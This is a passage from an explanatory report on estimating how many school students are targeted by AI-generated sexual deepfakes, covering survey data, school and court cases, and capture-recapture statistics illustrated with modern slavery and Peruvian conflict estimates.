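Other errors lower the figure. The interviews took place in households where a parent or caregiver also took part, which may have made some children reluctant to answer honestly. The survey left out children who don't use the internet, although a classmate can make a deepfake of them from a yearbook photo. It also missed victims who didn't know the image existed.

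Two American surveys found slightly higher shares, but neither limited its question to one year. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed about 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 6% of them said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and 13% personally knew someone who had been targeted. Some of Thorn's respondents had already left school, so the 6% does not describe school students alone.

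Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. It found that 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, and 11% of those had seen such content depicting themselves. That is about 64 teenagers, or 5% of the sample.

Common Sense Media's 5% is not directly comparable with Thorn's 6%, because its survey asked whether teenagers had seen AI sexual content featuring themselves, but not who made it or whether they had agreed to it. Its definition also included images of people in "revealing or suggestive clothing", and some teenagers had made the images themselves. Among teenagers who had seen any AI sexual content, about 13% of boys and 8% of girls had seen content featuring themselves, although the targets in known school cases are overwhelmingly girls. The difference between boys and girls falls just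 short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the 5% includes a fair number of jokes and experiments. The 5% also leaves out teenagers who heard that an image of them was going round but never saw it.

### Students who say they made one

Common Sense Media's most quoted finding is that 8% of teenagers had created AI-generated sexual content. The question covered any subject, including cartoon characters and celebrities, so the 8% is not the share who made a deepfake of a classmate.

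The survey's follow-up question doesn't establish that share. It asked the 231 teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had what "you or others" had created. Of these, 51% mentioned fictional characters, 36% (about 83 teenagers) peers, friends or other people they knew, 27% current or former partners, and 22% themselves. Roughly 105 of the 231 had made something and the other 126 only knew someone who had, so anywhere from none to all of the 83 could be describing images they made. The share of all teenagers who made a sexual image of a peer or friend could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 6%.

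Thorn asked young people directly whether they had made deepfake nudes, and 2% said they had, Education Week reported. In a sample of 1,200, that is about 24 people, so the finding that 27% of makers kept the images to themselves is based on six or seven respondents. That is enough to show that some makers do this, but too few to estimate reliably how many.

Students who make sexual deepfakes probably underreport it. Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that Supreet Mann, the lead researcher on the Common Sense Media survey, thinks its figures may be too low because teenagers are reluctant to admit behaviour that could alarm adults. Teenagers in later focus groups thought the numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low. Their impressions are weak evidence, because one boy who makes images of thirty girls can lead a whole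 school to think the behaviour is widespread.

### Who has heard of a case

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, asks students, teachers and parents whether they have heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school being shared. For *Hand in hand*, it surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, along with 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12. The surveys ran online between June and August 2025.

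| Had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at the school | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 15% | 12% |
| Teachers | 11% | 8% |
| Parents | 7% | 10% |

The earlier wave covered 1,316 students and 1,006 teachers, according to slides from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024). With samples of that size, a three-point fall is just large enough to be statistically significant, before allowing for rounding. But parents heard of more cases while students and teachers heard of fewer, which a change in the number of cases alone would not easily explain. Students may have stopped talking about deepfakes as the novelty wore off.

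Asking students whether they have heard of a case is useful for finding out how many people a school's response has to reach, but almost useless for estimating the number of victims. For example, in one invented set of 100 high schools with 1,000 students each, a boy at each of 12 schools makes images of five girls, and everyone at those schools hears about it. In a second set of the same size, every school has 20 victims, and only the victim and five friends know about each case. In both sets, 12% of students have heard of a case, but victims make up 0.06% of students in the first and 2% in the second.

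The same survey offers rare data on how schools respond to known cases. Of the about 64 teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake, 37 knew of one that a student had shared. Of those 37, 24% (about nine teachers) said the case went to law enforcement, and none said the student went unpunished. The Center for Democracy & Technology urges caution with a group this small. The results may also be skewed because teachers are more likely to hear about a case that ended in a suspension than one the principal settled in private.

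Only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on handling sexual deepfakes, and only 10% had learned in training whom to tell when a student receives or views one. Among students, 11% said their school had told them whom to tell. A student who wants to report a deepfake may therefore not know how, and the teacher she tells may not know where to send the report.

Teenagers are also reluctant to talk to school staff. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would feel comfortable talking to about disturbing AI-generated sexual content they had seen, 48% said close friends, 42% said parents or guardians, 13% said school counsellors or teachers, and 19% said no one. The question was about content they had seen, and a girl whose own face is in the image may behave differently.

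### What principals know

According to *Students are using AI to mock and humiliate teachers* (2026), 13% of school principals reported bullying that involved AI-generated deepfakes during the 2023 and 2024 school years. The share was 20% in middle schools and 22% in high schools. These figures cover any deepfake used for bullying, including non-sexual ones such as a faked recording of a student insulting a friend.

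A British survey found a higher figure because its question was broader still. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports that two in five head teachers surveyed had experienced pupils' images being misused, manipulated or used in a blackmail attempt. Reposting a real photograph from a school website could fit that description without any use of AI. Fewer than half of the heads said their school's process for getting consent to use pupils' images took account of AI deepfakes.

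Each principal reports on a whole school, so the share of principals who know of a case depends heavily on how victims are spread across schools. Suppose that 1% of students are victims in a year and every high school has 500 students, an average of five victims per school. Nearly every school will have a case if each deepfake maker targets one girl, but far fewer will if each maker targets many.

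| Girls targeted by each maker | Share of schools with at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 25 | 18% |

These shares assume that makers are spread randomly across schools (a Poisson distribution). A survey in which 22% of principals report a case would suggest that principals hear about almost everything if the typical maker targets 25 girls, but that most principals hear nothing if the typical maker targets one. The known cases involve large groups, with more than 30 girls targeted at Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023, and about 50 at a school in Iowa. These cases are a poor guide to the typical one because large groups are the most likely to make the news.

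Principals also have to recognise a deepfake to report one in a survey. Many educators know little about the risk, according to data reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). A principal who assumes a nude photograph is real will punish the student who shared it and then answer no to a question about AI.

### How much principals expect to hear

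Principals may not realise how much students leave unreported. *Building More Trust in School Threat Reporting* (Diliberti, Moore and Jackson, 2025) compares surveys of principals and students by RAND, an American research institute. The surveys covered threats to school safety in general, not deepfakes. In October 2024, 99% of 961 principals were confident that a student or other member of the school community who learned of a possible threat would report it, including 64% who were very confident. Of 1,250 school students aged 12 to 21 surveyed in February 2025, only 11% said that students report most or all of the threats they see or hear. Another 31% said some, 27% said almost none, and 31% were unsure.

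The gap is smaller than it looks, since the two groups answered different questions. The principals judged whether word of a threat would reach the authorities, and the students judged how often their classmates speak up. Both can be right when a threat has many witnesses. If 20 students see a threatening post and each has a 10% chance of telling an adult, the chance that at least one of them does is

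> 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A principal with that experience has good reason to be confident. But the same calculation gives only 27% when three students have seen the post. A threat against a whole school often spreads widely, while a nude image in a small group chat may have only three viewers, all friends of the boy who made it. If so, a principal who relies on experience with bomb hoaxes and posts about shootings will be too confident about deepfakes.

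The reasons students gave for threats going unreported probably apply to deepfakes too. Among 1,102 students who thought that threats went unreported at least some of the time or were unsure, 40% said the main reason was not knowing whether a threat was serious enough. A quarter said that students don't want to get anyone in trouble, 17% that they don't trust the school to keep them anonymous, 12% that they don't trust it to do anything, and 6% that they don't know how to report. A new online form would help with the last of these problems but do little about the others.

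### Cases that reached the press

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, worked with the magazine WIRED to map school cases involving nudifiers, which are apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The map, introduced in Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, links to articles on 88 cases in 28 countries, with more than 640 victims in total. Indicator points out that the real number of victims is much larger, since many of the articles don't give the number of students affected.

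The average of about seven victims per case is therefore too low, but a few large cases also account for much of the total. If the map includes the Westfield and Iowa cases and one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where families allege at least 59 victims, those three make up more than a fifth of the victims it counts. One more case the size of Lancaster's would raise the number of victims by almost 10% and the number of cases by about 1%.

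*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026) collects 1,331 child-related incidents, but they cover every kind of AI harm to children, so the total can't serve as a count of deepfakes. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police then handcuffed a student. Each incident is one entry however many children it involved, so the case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a nudifier on photographs of their classmates, counts the same as a case with one victim. About 86% of the entries come from the OECD's automated monitor of news stories. The paper uses "prevalence" to mean how often a type of harm appears among the incidents, which is a share of news reports, not of children.

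### Why dividing one figure by another fails

The sources above differ in whom they asked, what they asked about and when.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Children who knew of a sexual deepfake of themselves | Past year | Up to 4%; 1.2 million in total |
| Thorn | Americans aged 13 to 20 | Victims of deepfake nudes | Ever | 6% |
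| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers who saw AI sexual content of themselves | Ever | About 5% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | American students, grades 9 to 12 | Students who heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at school | 2024–25 | 12% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | American teachers, grades 6 to 12 | Teachers who heard of one | 2024–25 | 8% |
| *Students are using AI to mock and humiliate teachers* | School principals | Schools with any deepfake bullying | 2023 and 2024 school years | 13% |
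| Indicator | Press reports in 28 countries | School cases involving nudifiers | All years | 88 cases, over 640 victims |

Indicator cites UNICEF's total of 1.2 million victims to show that its own map, with 640 victims, covers only a small part of the problem. That is a fair comparison of scale, but dividing the map's figure by UNICEF's, which gives about one in 1,900, doesn't produce a reporting rate. The map covers several years and 28 countries, while UNICEF's total covers one year and 11 countries. Many of the victims in UNICEF's total may also never have been the subject of a school case, because a stranger or a relative made the image.

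Dividing the teachers' 8% by the students' 12% gives two-thirds, but this is not the share of cases that reach staff, because both figures measure how many people have heard of a case. Every teacher in a school could hear about the same case and miss many others. The two figures are the closest to a matched pair, since they come from the same organisation and year and use the same definition, but the teacher figure also covers grades 6 to 8, which the student figure does not. Teachers who heard a rumour may also never have passed it on.

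Dividing the share of principals who report a case by the share of young people who are victims does not give a meaningful reporting rate. If 22% of high school principals report a case and 6% of young people are victims, the "reporting rate" is 367%. A rate above 100% is easy to reject, but the same method gives a believable and equally meaningless number when the share of principals is the smaller of the two.

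### Lancaster and Syracuse

A lawsuit against Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, shows how many different counts a single case can produce. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* and O'Brien's *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students* (2026) reported the first complaint in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises the second amended complaint, which the families filed on 23 November. The court has made no findings on the allegations in that complaint.

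According to the complaint, two male students used AI image generators to make about 350 sexually explicit images of at least 59 girls. They allegedly took the source photos from yearbooks, school photos, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, and the images spread through services including Discord. An anonymous tip in November 2023 warned that a student was making nude images of classmates. The plaintiffs, 13 female students and 18 parents, allege that the school failed to report the tip or investigate it properly, and that the boys continued until at least May 2024. The complaint also states that both boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children and criminal conspiracy, but Bot Mutiny had not confirmed the pleas in court records.

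In July 2026 the school asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had fulfilled its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).

If the families are right about the images, a survey that reached every student and got honest answers would count up to 59 victims, depending on how many of the girls knew. A survey of principals would count one school, an incident database would add one entry, and a count of images would add 350. The tip concerned one student, so an accurate school log in November 2023 would have shown one report about one boy. Comparing that log with the number of victims would later show one report for 59 girls, even though staff knew of the case and had recorded it.

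A second lawsuit illustrates the difficulty of counting deepfakes separately from real images. In October 2026, two former students of Syracuse High School in Utah sued the Davis School District over nude photographs, some real and some fake, that boys had allegedly shared. KSL's *Former Syracuse students sue school district over alleged sexual harassment* describes a claim under Title IX, the sex discrimination law, that school officials knew of the harassment and did nothing. The plaintiffs also allege that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). Even a diligent school might log such a case once, under "nude images", without recording how many of the images were deepfakes.

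### What a valid reporting rate would need

No two published sources match well enough to calculate a reporting rate for schools. A valid rate needs counts of victims and recorded cases from the same schools and school year, with the same definition of a sexual deepfake and the same unit of counting. The study of rapes at nine colleges made this kind of comparison for campus crime, using a confidential survey and the colleges' official crime figures. Nobody has published an equivalent study for schools.

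The survey half would ask students whether anyone had made or shared a fake sexual image of them since the start of the school year. It would then ask those who said yes whether an adult at the school found out, and how. The records half would require each school to provide an anonymous list of cases, with the number of students depicted in each. Comparing the two would separate victims no adult at school knew about from those staff knew about but did not record.

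The unit counted matters as much as the definition. Suppose that 32 makers at the participating schools each target ten different girls, and that the schools record eight of these 32 cases. The schools have then recorded a quarter of both the cases and the 320 victims. An analyst who divides the eight recorded cases by the 320 surveyed victims will get 2.5%, and her multiplier will be 40 instead of 4.

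Because victims come in groups, a study needs many schools as well as many students. If the true rate were 1% and each maker had ten victims, a survey of all 32,000 students at 40 schools of 800 would find about 320 victims, but they would come from only about 32 sets of images. The 95% confidence interval would therefore run from roughly 0.65% to 1.35%. Interviewing 100 students at each of 320 schools would take the same number of interviews and narrow the interval to about 0.84% to 1.16%. However, 320 schools would have to open their records.

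Persuading schools to take part would be the hard part. Those that agreed would probably have the best records, so the reporting rate would be too high for schools in general. It would also be too high because students can't tell researchers about images they have never heard of. Asking students anonymously about images they had made could give a rough idea of how many such cases there were. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do when a child discloses abuse, since many adults who work with children have a legal duty to report it. An anonymous questionnaire would avoid most of that difficulty, but researchers couldn't check whether a particular student's case was in the school's files, so they could compare only totals.

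## Can overlapping lists reveal cases that no list holds?

Where nobody can survey the victims, researchers can sometimes use capture-recapture, which estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between existing records. If the police and a helpline each keep a list of sexual deepfake cases and hardly any case appears on both, there are probably many more cases on neither list. If most cases appear on both, there are probably few others.

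The name comes from fieldwork on animals. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the method with a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, and a later catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish. Since a fifth of the second catch was marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the pond, which would then hold about 500. With more than two lists, statisticians usually call the method multiple systems estimation.

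People have long argued about whether overlapping lists can reveal cases that no list holds. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces similar ideas to John Graunt, who estimated London's population in the 1660s. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet recommended the approach for censuses in the 1820s but dropped it when a critic questioned its assumptions, and people still raise the same objections today.

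### The two-list estimate

In an invented city with 20,000 school students, 200 become targets of a sexual deepfake in one year, but nobody knows the total. The police list has 60 of the cases, a helpline's list has 50, and 15 are on both lists.

Call the unknown total N, the chance that the police hold a case p, and the chance that the helpline holds it q. The police list should then have about N × p cases and the helpline list about N × q. If a place on one list doesn't change the chance of a place on the other, about N × p × q cases should be on both. Multiplying the two list sizes and dividing by the overlap cancels p and q and leaves N:

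> N = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200

Proportions give the same result. The police hold 15 of the helpline's 50 cases, or 30%. If the helpline's cases are typical in this respect, the police hold 30% of all cases. Since they hold 60, the total would be 200. The two lists together contain 95 different cases, so 105 would be on neither.

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, runs slightly high when the overlap is small. An overlap of 10 would give 300 and an overlap of 20 would give 150, so bad luck in one direction costs more than bad luck in the other. With no overlap at all, the formula has no answer. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

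> N = (61 × 51) ÷ 16 − 1 ≈ 193

The usual 95% confidence interval around Chapman's figure runs from about 128 to 259. The interval is wide, but it excludes the possibility that the two lists hold nearly all the cases.

### Four assumptions

The estimate depends on four conditions. The population must be closed, meaning that both lists describe the same set of cases. Analysts must match records correctly, and the lists must be independent. Every case must also have some chance of getting onto a list. The table shows what happens when each condition fails on its own.

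| What goes wrong | Police | Helpline | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 200 |
| The helpline refers callers to the police | 60 | 50 | 25 | 120 | 200 |
| Victims call the helpline to avoid the police | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 | 200 |
| Analysts miss a third of the matches | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| The lists cover different years that share four months | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 | 200 a year |
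| Another 100 cases can't reach either list | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 300 |

Referrals are a form of list dependence. They enlarge the overlap without adding information about other cases, so the formula overstates how complete the lists are. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) point out that both the simple formula and Chapman's version give estimates that are too low whenever being included once makes a case more likely to be included again. Good records can correct this. If the police file shows that 13 of its 60 cases came only through the helpline, an analyst can remove them, leaving 47 police cases, about 12 of them shared, and an estimate of 196.

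Avoidance has the opposite effect. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes victims who report to a campaign group and would be very unlikely to report to the state but very likely to report to a church. The campaign group's list then overlaps too little with the state's and too much with the church's. If a helpline encourages some callers to go to the police and serves others who fear the police, the first group raises its overlap with police records and the second lowers it, and two lists can't show which effect is larger.

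Matching records is hard when a police file has a legal name and a helpline has only a first name and a town. Missed matches raise the estimate and false matches lower it. Five false matches would give an overlap of 20 and an estimate of 150. Records that don't belong also distort the estimate. If the helpline's list included ten extra cases in which the photographs were real, the estimate would be 60 × 60 ÷ 15 = 240.

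The two lists in the table may cover different years because the police count by calendar year and the helpline by school year. An analyst can keep only the four shared months, in which the police have 20 cases, the helpline has about 17, and about 5 appear on both lists. These counts give an estimate of 68 cases, close to a third of 200. Van der Heijden and Cruyff (2020), in *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation*, address the more general problem of lists that cover overlapping periods, regions or age groups.

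### Cases that can't reach any list

The last row of the table matters most for schools. The 100 extra cases don't change the 60, the 50 or the 15, so the estimate stays at 200 when the truth is 300. More data of the same kind would make this worse, because the interval would become narrower relative to the estimate while the estimate stayed too low. With ten times as many cases everywhere, the interval would run from about 1,760 to 2,220, and the true number would be 3,000.

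Overlapping lists can miss cases that institutions keep quiet. Suppose a head teacher deals with a case privately, assures the parents that the images are gone and asks them to leave the matter with the school. The parents don't call the police or a helpline, and the school tells nobody, so the case has no chance of appearing on anyone else's list. Victims who tell no one also have no chance of being listed.

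Silence is rarely that complete, and a few families will go outside the school. If 6 of the 100 cases reached the police and 10 reached the helpline, the two chances multiplied would put an average of 0.6 on both. The estimate would then be

> (66 × 60) ÷ 15.6 ≈ 254

which recovers about half of the hidden 100. Estimating the silent schools separately would give the right answer on average, since 6 × 10 ÷ 0.6 = 100. But analysts would have to know which schools were silent, and a real overlap is a whole number. An overlap of one would give 60, and an overlap of zero would give nothing.

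Some cases are also harder to find than others, even when no one deliberately stays silent. Binette and Steorts show that when the same people are hard to find for both lists, the two-list estimate can only be too low. In one of their examples, the two lists together hold 20% of all cases, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total. Because referrals and unreachable cases also lower the estimate, researchers often treat it as a minimum, which is safe only if they can rule out avoidance and missed matches.

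### Adding a third list

A third list makes it possible to measure how strongly the first two depend on each other. In the city where the helpline refers callers to the police, two lists gave an estimate of 120 cases. Platforms there also keep a list of image takedown requests, which includes 40% of the cases in every group.

| Police | Helpline | On the takedown list | Not on the takedown list |
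|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| Yes | No | 14 | 21 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| No | No | 46 | ? |

The standard tool is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each count as a sum of effects. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) writes out the version for three lists. With P, H and T equal to 1 for a case on the police, helpline or takedown list and 0 otherwise, it is

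> log(expected count) = a + b₁P + b₂H + b₃T + c₁PH + c₂PT + c₃HT + dPHT

The b terms reflect how long each list is. The c terms measure the dependence within each pair, so c₁ captures the referrals. The last term, d, allows the dependence between two lists to differ according to whether a case is on the third. The model has eight unknowns and the table has only seven counts. Statisticians normally solve this by setting d to zero, which leads to a formula for the missing cell:

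> missing = (all three × police only × helpline only × takedown only) ÷ (police and helpline only × police and takedown only × helpline and takedown only)

> (10 × 21 × 15 × 46) ÷ (15 × 14 × 10) = 69

The lists hold 131 different cases, and adding 69 gives the correct total of 200.

The formula compares odds. Among cases on the takedown list, the odds that the police hold a case are 10 to 10 if the helpline holds it and 14 to 46 if it doesn't, so they are about 3.3 times as high for helpline cases. Setting d to zero means assuming that the same ratio applies to cases not on the takedown list. There, the odds for helpline cases are 15 to 15, and the ratio is the same only if the unknown count is 69.

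That assumption could easily be wrong. Helpline staff might send callers to the police mainly when nobody has asked a platform to remove the image, which would make the dependence stronger among cases not on the takedown list. If the ratio there were twice as high, the missing cell would hold 138 cases and the total would be 269. If it were half as high, the total would be about 166. All three versions fit the seven known counts exactly, so no test on those counts can show which is right. The 100 cases in silent schools also remain missing, because they can't appear on the third list either.

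Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every estimate of total cases from overlapping lists needs an assumption about how the cases on no list relate to the others, which researchers can't test with the data. They advise against publishing an estimate unless researchers can justify an assumption from what they know about the lists.

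Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Four lists together hold 4,400 deaths, three compiled from interviews with refugees and the fourth from exhumation reports. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 deaths, Human Rights Watch's has 685, and 108 are on both. If those two lists are independent, the two-list formula gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The standard assumption for four lists gives 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower estimate because the two organisations interviewed in similar places and made no effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. The four-list assumption equates ratios of odds ratios, so few people could explain what it implies about refugees.

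Researchers can also record whatever affects a case's chance of detection, such as age or region, and assume that the lists are independent among similar cases. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as the main alternative to dropping the last term. This assumption is stricter, and it fails if the records omit something important, such as whether a victim's school discourages complaints.

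A wrong assumption may not show up in the results. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) simulated lost records where the true total was known. When the losses depended on the type of event, intervals that should have contained the true total 95% of the time contained it 19% of the time, with no warning in the output.

### How many victims of modern slavery?

The UK government used this method for its best-known figure on modern slavery, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and domestic servitude. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, began with 2,744 potential victims known to the authorities in 2013. He grouped the sources into five lists, from local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies and members of the public. Only 221 people, or 8%, appeared on more than one list.

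Silverman's log-linear model kept the dependence terms for six of the ten pairs of lists and left out the rest because they did too little to improve the fit. People known to a local authority were more likely to be known to the police or a charity too, which may reflect referrals. Cases from the public were less likely to appear on most other lists. The model estimated 11,313 victims in total, with an interval of roughly 10,000 to 13,000. Silverman called the findings tentative. The figure helped make the case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and in 2018 the Home Office still described it as the most robust estimate.

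Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, object first to the narrow interval. The procedure uses the data to decide which terms to keep, then calculates the interval as though those terms had been known to be correct from the start. To test the effect, they generated 10,000 artificial data sets similar to the real one, in which the number of victims on no list was 8,432. The procedure's 95% intervals contained that number 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. Keeping all ten pair terms raised the share of intervals containing the true number to 94.4%, but on the real data it widened the interval to between 6,155 and 20,761.

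Whitehead and colleagues also question the decision to leave out every term that involves three or more lists. They started with a model that included the three-list terms and removed the least useful terms one by one. This gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap Silverman's. Their model scores better than his on one standard criterion for comparing models, but worse on another.

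Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). According to a response by Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), they argued that the simulation should have left out the four pair terms for which Silverman had found too little evidence. Whitehead and colleagues answered that a sound procedure should work whether or not those terms are zero. They also cite a later interval by Silverman of 9,300 to 14,300, which allows for the choice of terms but still assumes that no three-list terms exist. Silverman acknowledged in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020) that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers.

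Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals by treating everyone on one list as the whole population and estimating its size from the other lists. For example, 94 people were on the local authorities' list, and 40 of them also appeared on other lists, so the method should recover 94 from how the other lists overlap among those 40. Across ten such tests with British, Dutch and Australian data, estimates from a procedure much like Silverman's were typically about 16% too low, and the intervals contained the true total in nine of the ten tests.

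Those results are encouraging, but they show nothing about people whom no agency could reach, because everyone in the tests was on a list. Binette and Steorts also found that a tiny change in the threshold for keeping a term moved the upper end of the British interval from about 15,000 to 30,000. In a separate calculation, fairly modest differences in how easy people are to find could halve the estimate, and using six lists instead of three hardly helped.

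The critics are right about the interval. The data support a range closer to 6,000 to 21,000, and even that assumes no three-list effects. Whitehead and colleagues go further and suggest dropping the estimate and tracking the number of known victims instead. But that number, like any count of reports, can rise because detection improves. Referrals to the national system for identifying victims rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024, and according to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), it is unclear whether the number of victims rose, detection improved, or both.

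Official advice has changed twice. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, partly because of the statistical model. The Commissioner's review, by researchers at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman also worked, calls the method the most cost-efficient and least biased way to estimate the total. But the Home Office would have to stop merging repeat referrals into a single record, because merging erases the overlap. The same condition would apply to AI harms.

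### Who killed how many in Peru?

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used the method in 2003 to estimate how many people were killed or disappeared in the conflict of 1980 to 2000 between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Its estimate was 69,280, with a range of 61,007 to 77,552. According to the Commissioner's review, news reports rarely gave the range and said only that nearly 70,000 had died. The commission attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path and 30% to the state.

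Human rights organisations had documented many of the state's victims but few of Shining Path's, so the lists shared very few Shining Path cases. The commission's statisticians therefore estimated Shining Path's victims indirectly, by subtracting their estimate for the state from their estimate for several perpetrators combined. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the records and estimated Shining Path's victims directly. He put the total at about 48,000 deaths and attributed more of them to the state than to Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the original estimate, published a rebuttal that year, and Rendon published a reply.

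An invented example with two lists shows how subtraction can go wrong. Suppose the state and the guerrillas each killed 20,000 people. A commission records 20% of the state's victims and 40% of the guerrillas', while human rights groups record 20% and 1%. The commission's list has 12,000 names, the other has 4,200, and 880 are on both. The combined estimate is

> (12,000 × 4,200) ÷ 880 ≈ 57,300

instead of 40,000. Subtracting the state's 20,000 leaves 37,300 for the guerrillas, almost twice the true figure. The error arises because the combined list mixes victims whom both organisations could find with victims whom mostly one could find. A model with three lists, like the commission's, can correct for some of this.

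Direct estimates have a different weakness in that a few matches can change them substantially. If the commission had listed 3,000 of the guerrillas' victims in some region, other groups had listed 100 and ten were on both lists, the estimate would be 30,000. Five more matches would lower it to 20,000. Peru's records overlap little for the deaths in dispute, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of method.

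### Could the AI incident databases serve as two lists?

The formula may not suit the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, although both are incomplete lists of AI incidents. About two-thirds of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' merged collection appeared only in the OECD monitor. A small overlap would normally suggest that many incidents are missing from both lists.

But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, both databases gather news reports, so a harm that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering either. Suppose 1,000 students are victims of sexual deepfakes in separate cases and the press reports 25 of them. Each database records ten of those, and four appear in both, so the estimate is 10 × 10 ÷ 4 = 25. That is the correct number of cases reported in the press, but it misses the other 97.5%.

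Even an estimate of 25 is optimistic, because both databases tend to include big stories and miss local ones. If both include the five cases that made national news and each independently finds a quarter of the other 20, the databases again hold ten cases each, but they share about six, and the estimate falls to 16.

Differences in what counts as one incident instead make the estimate too high. The OECD monitor can split one event into several entries, while the AI Incident Database's editors can add later reports to an existing incident. Suppose one database has 100 incidents and the other 80, with 40 in common, so that the correct estimate is 200. If the second database splits each of its 80 incidents into two entries and an analyst matches only one of each pair, its list grows to 160 and the estimate to 400. Composite entries can't be matched case by case, because an entry about thousands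 of chatbot conversations doesn't identify any of them. The analyst would also have to remove the monitor's hazards before making an estimate.

After a careful clean-up, the calculation might show editors how much press coverage their databases miss. It couldn't estimate how often AI harms people.

### A better set of lists

For sexual deepfakes of students, five sources would come closer to what the method needs, because cases reach them in different ways.

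| List | How a case gets onto it | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline | A victim or parent calls | People | Refers callers to the police |
| Police | Someone reports an offence | Offences, sometimes with many victims | Few victims report |
| Takedown requests | Someone asks a platform to remove an image | Images or links | Misses images in private chats |
| School records | Staff learn of a case and write it down | Incidents | Omits cases that staff settle quietly |
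| Survey | Researchers select a student at random | People | Misses victims who don't know or won't say |

All five would have to count the same thing, preferably each student depicted during one school year. In the Lancaster case, one incident allegedly involved 59 girls and about 350 images, so matching incidents to images would give a meaningless estimate. Each organisation should also record who referred a case to it. Every organisation could protect victims' names by running each name and date of birth through the same program, which turns them into a code that outsiders can't reverse. A misspelled name would produce a different code, though, and the missed match would raise the estimate.

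The survey is the most valuable of the five because researchers control who is included. Binette and Steorts note that animal studies often rely on this control, which slavery studies lack. Britain's 2011 census had it, since statisticians ran a separate survey to estimate how many people the census had missed. A random sample should include the same share of the cases that reached the police as of those that didn't, which makes the survey and the police list independent by design.

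In the invented city, researchers survey a random 5,000 of the 20,000 students. If there are 300 victims, including the 100 in silent schools, the sample should contain 75 of them, and the police should hold the cases of 15 of those 75. The estimate is then

> (60 × 75) ÷ 15 = 300

Comparing the helpline's list with the same police file gave an estimate of 200 because no case from a silent school could reach the helpline. A survey of victims wouldn't require researchers to match names, since they could ask each victim whether the police knew. They should draw the sample from households, because silent schools could refuse access.

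This calculation is equivalent to the multiplier from the victimization surveys. If the police know of 15 of the 75 victims in the sample, the reporting rate is 20% and the multiplier is 5. Multiplying the 60 victims on the police list by 5 gives 300. The researchers could get the same total without the list, because the sample contains a quarter of the students and 4 times 75 is also 300. The list becomes useful when some victims don't disclose their experience in the survey. If only two in five disclose it, the survey finds 30 victims, and scaling up by 4 gives 120. The police would know of 6 of those 30, and 60 × 30 ÷ 6 is still 300.

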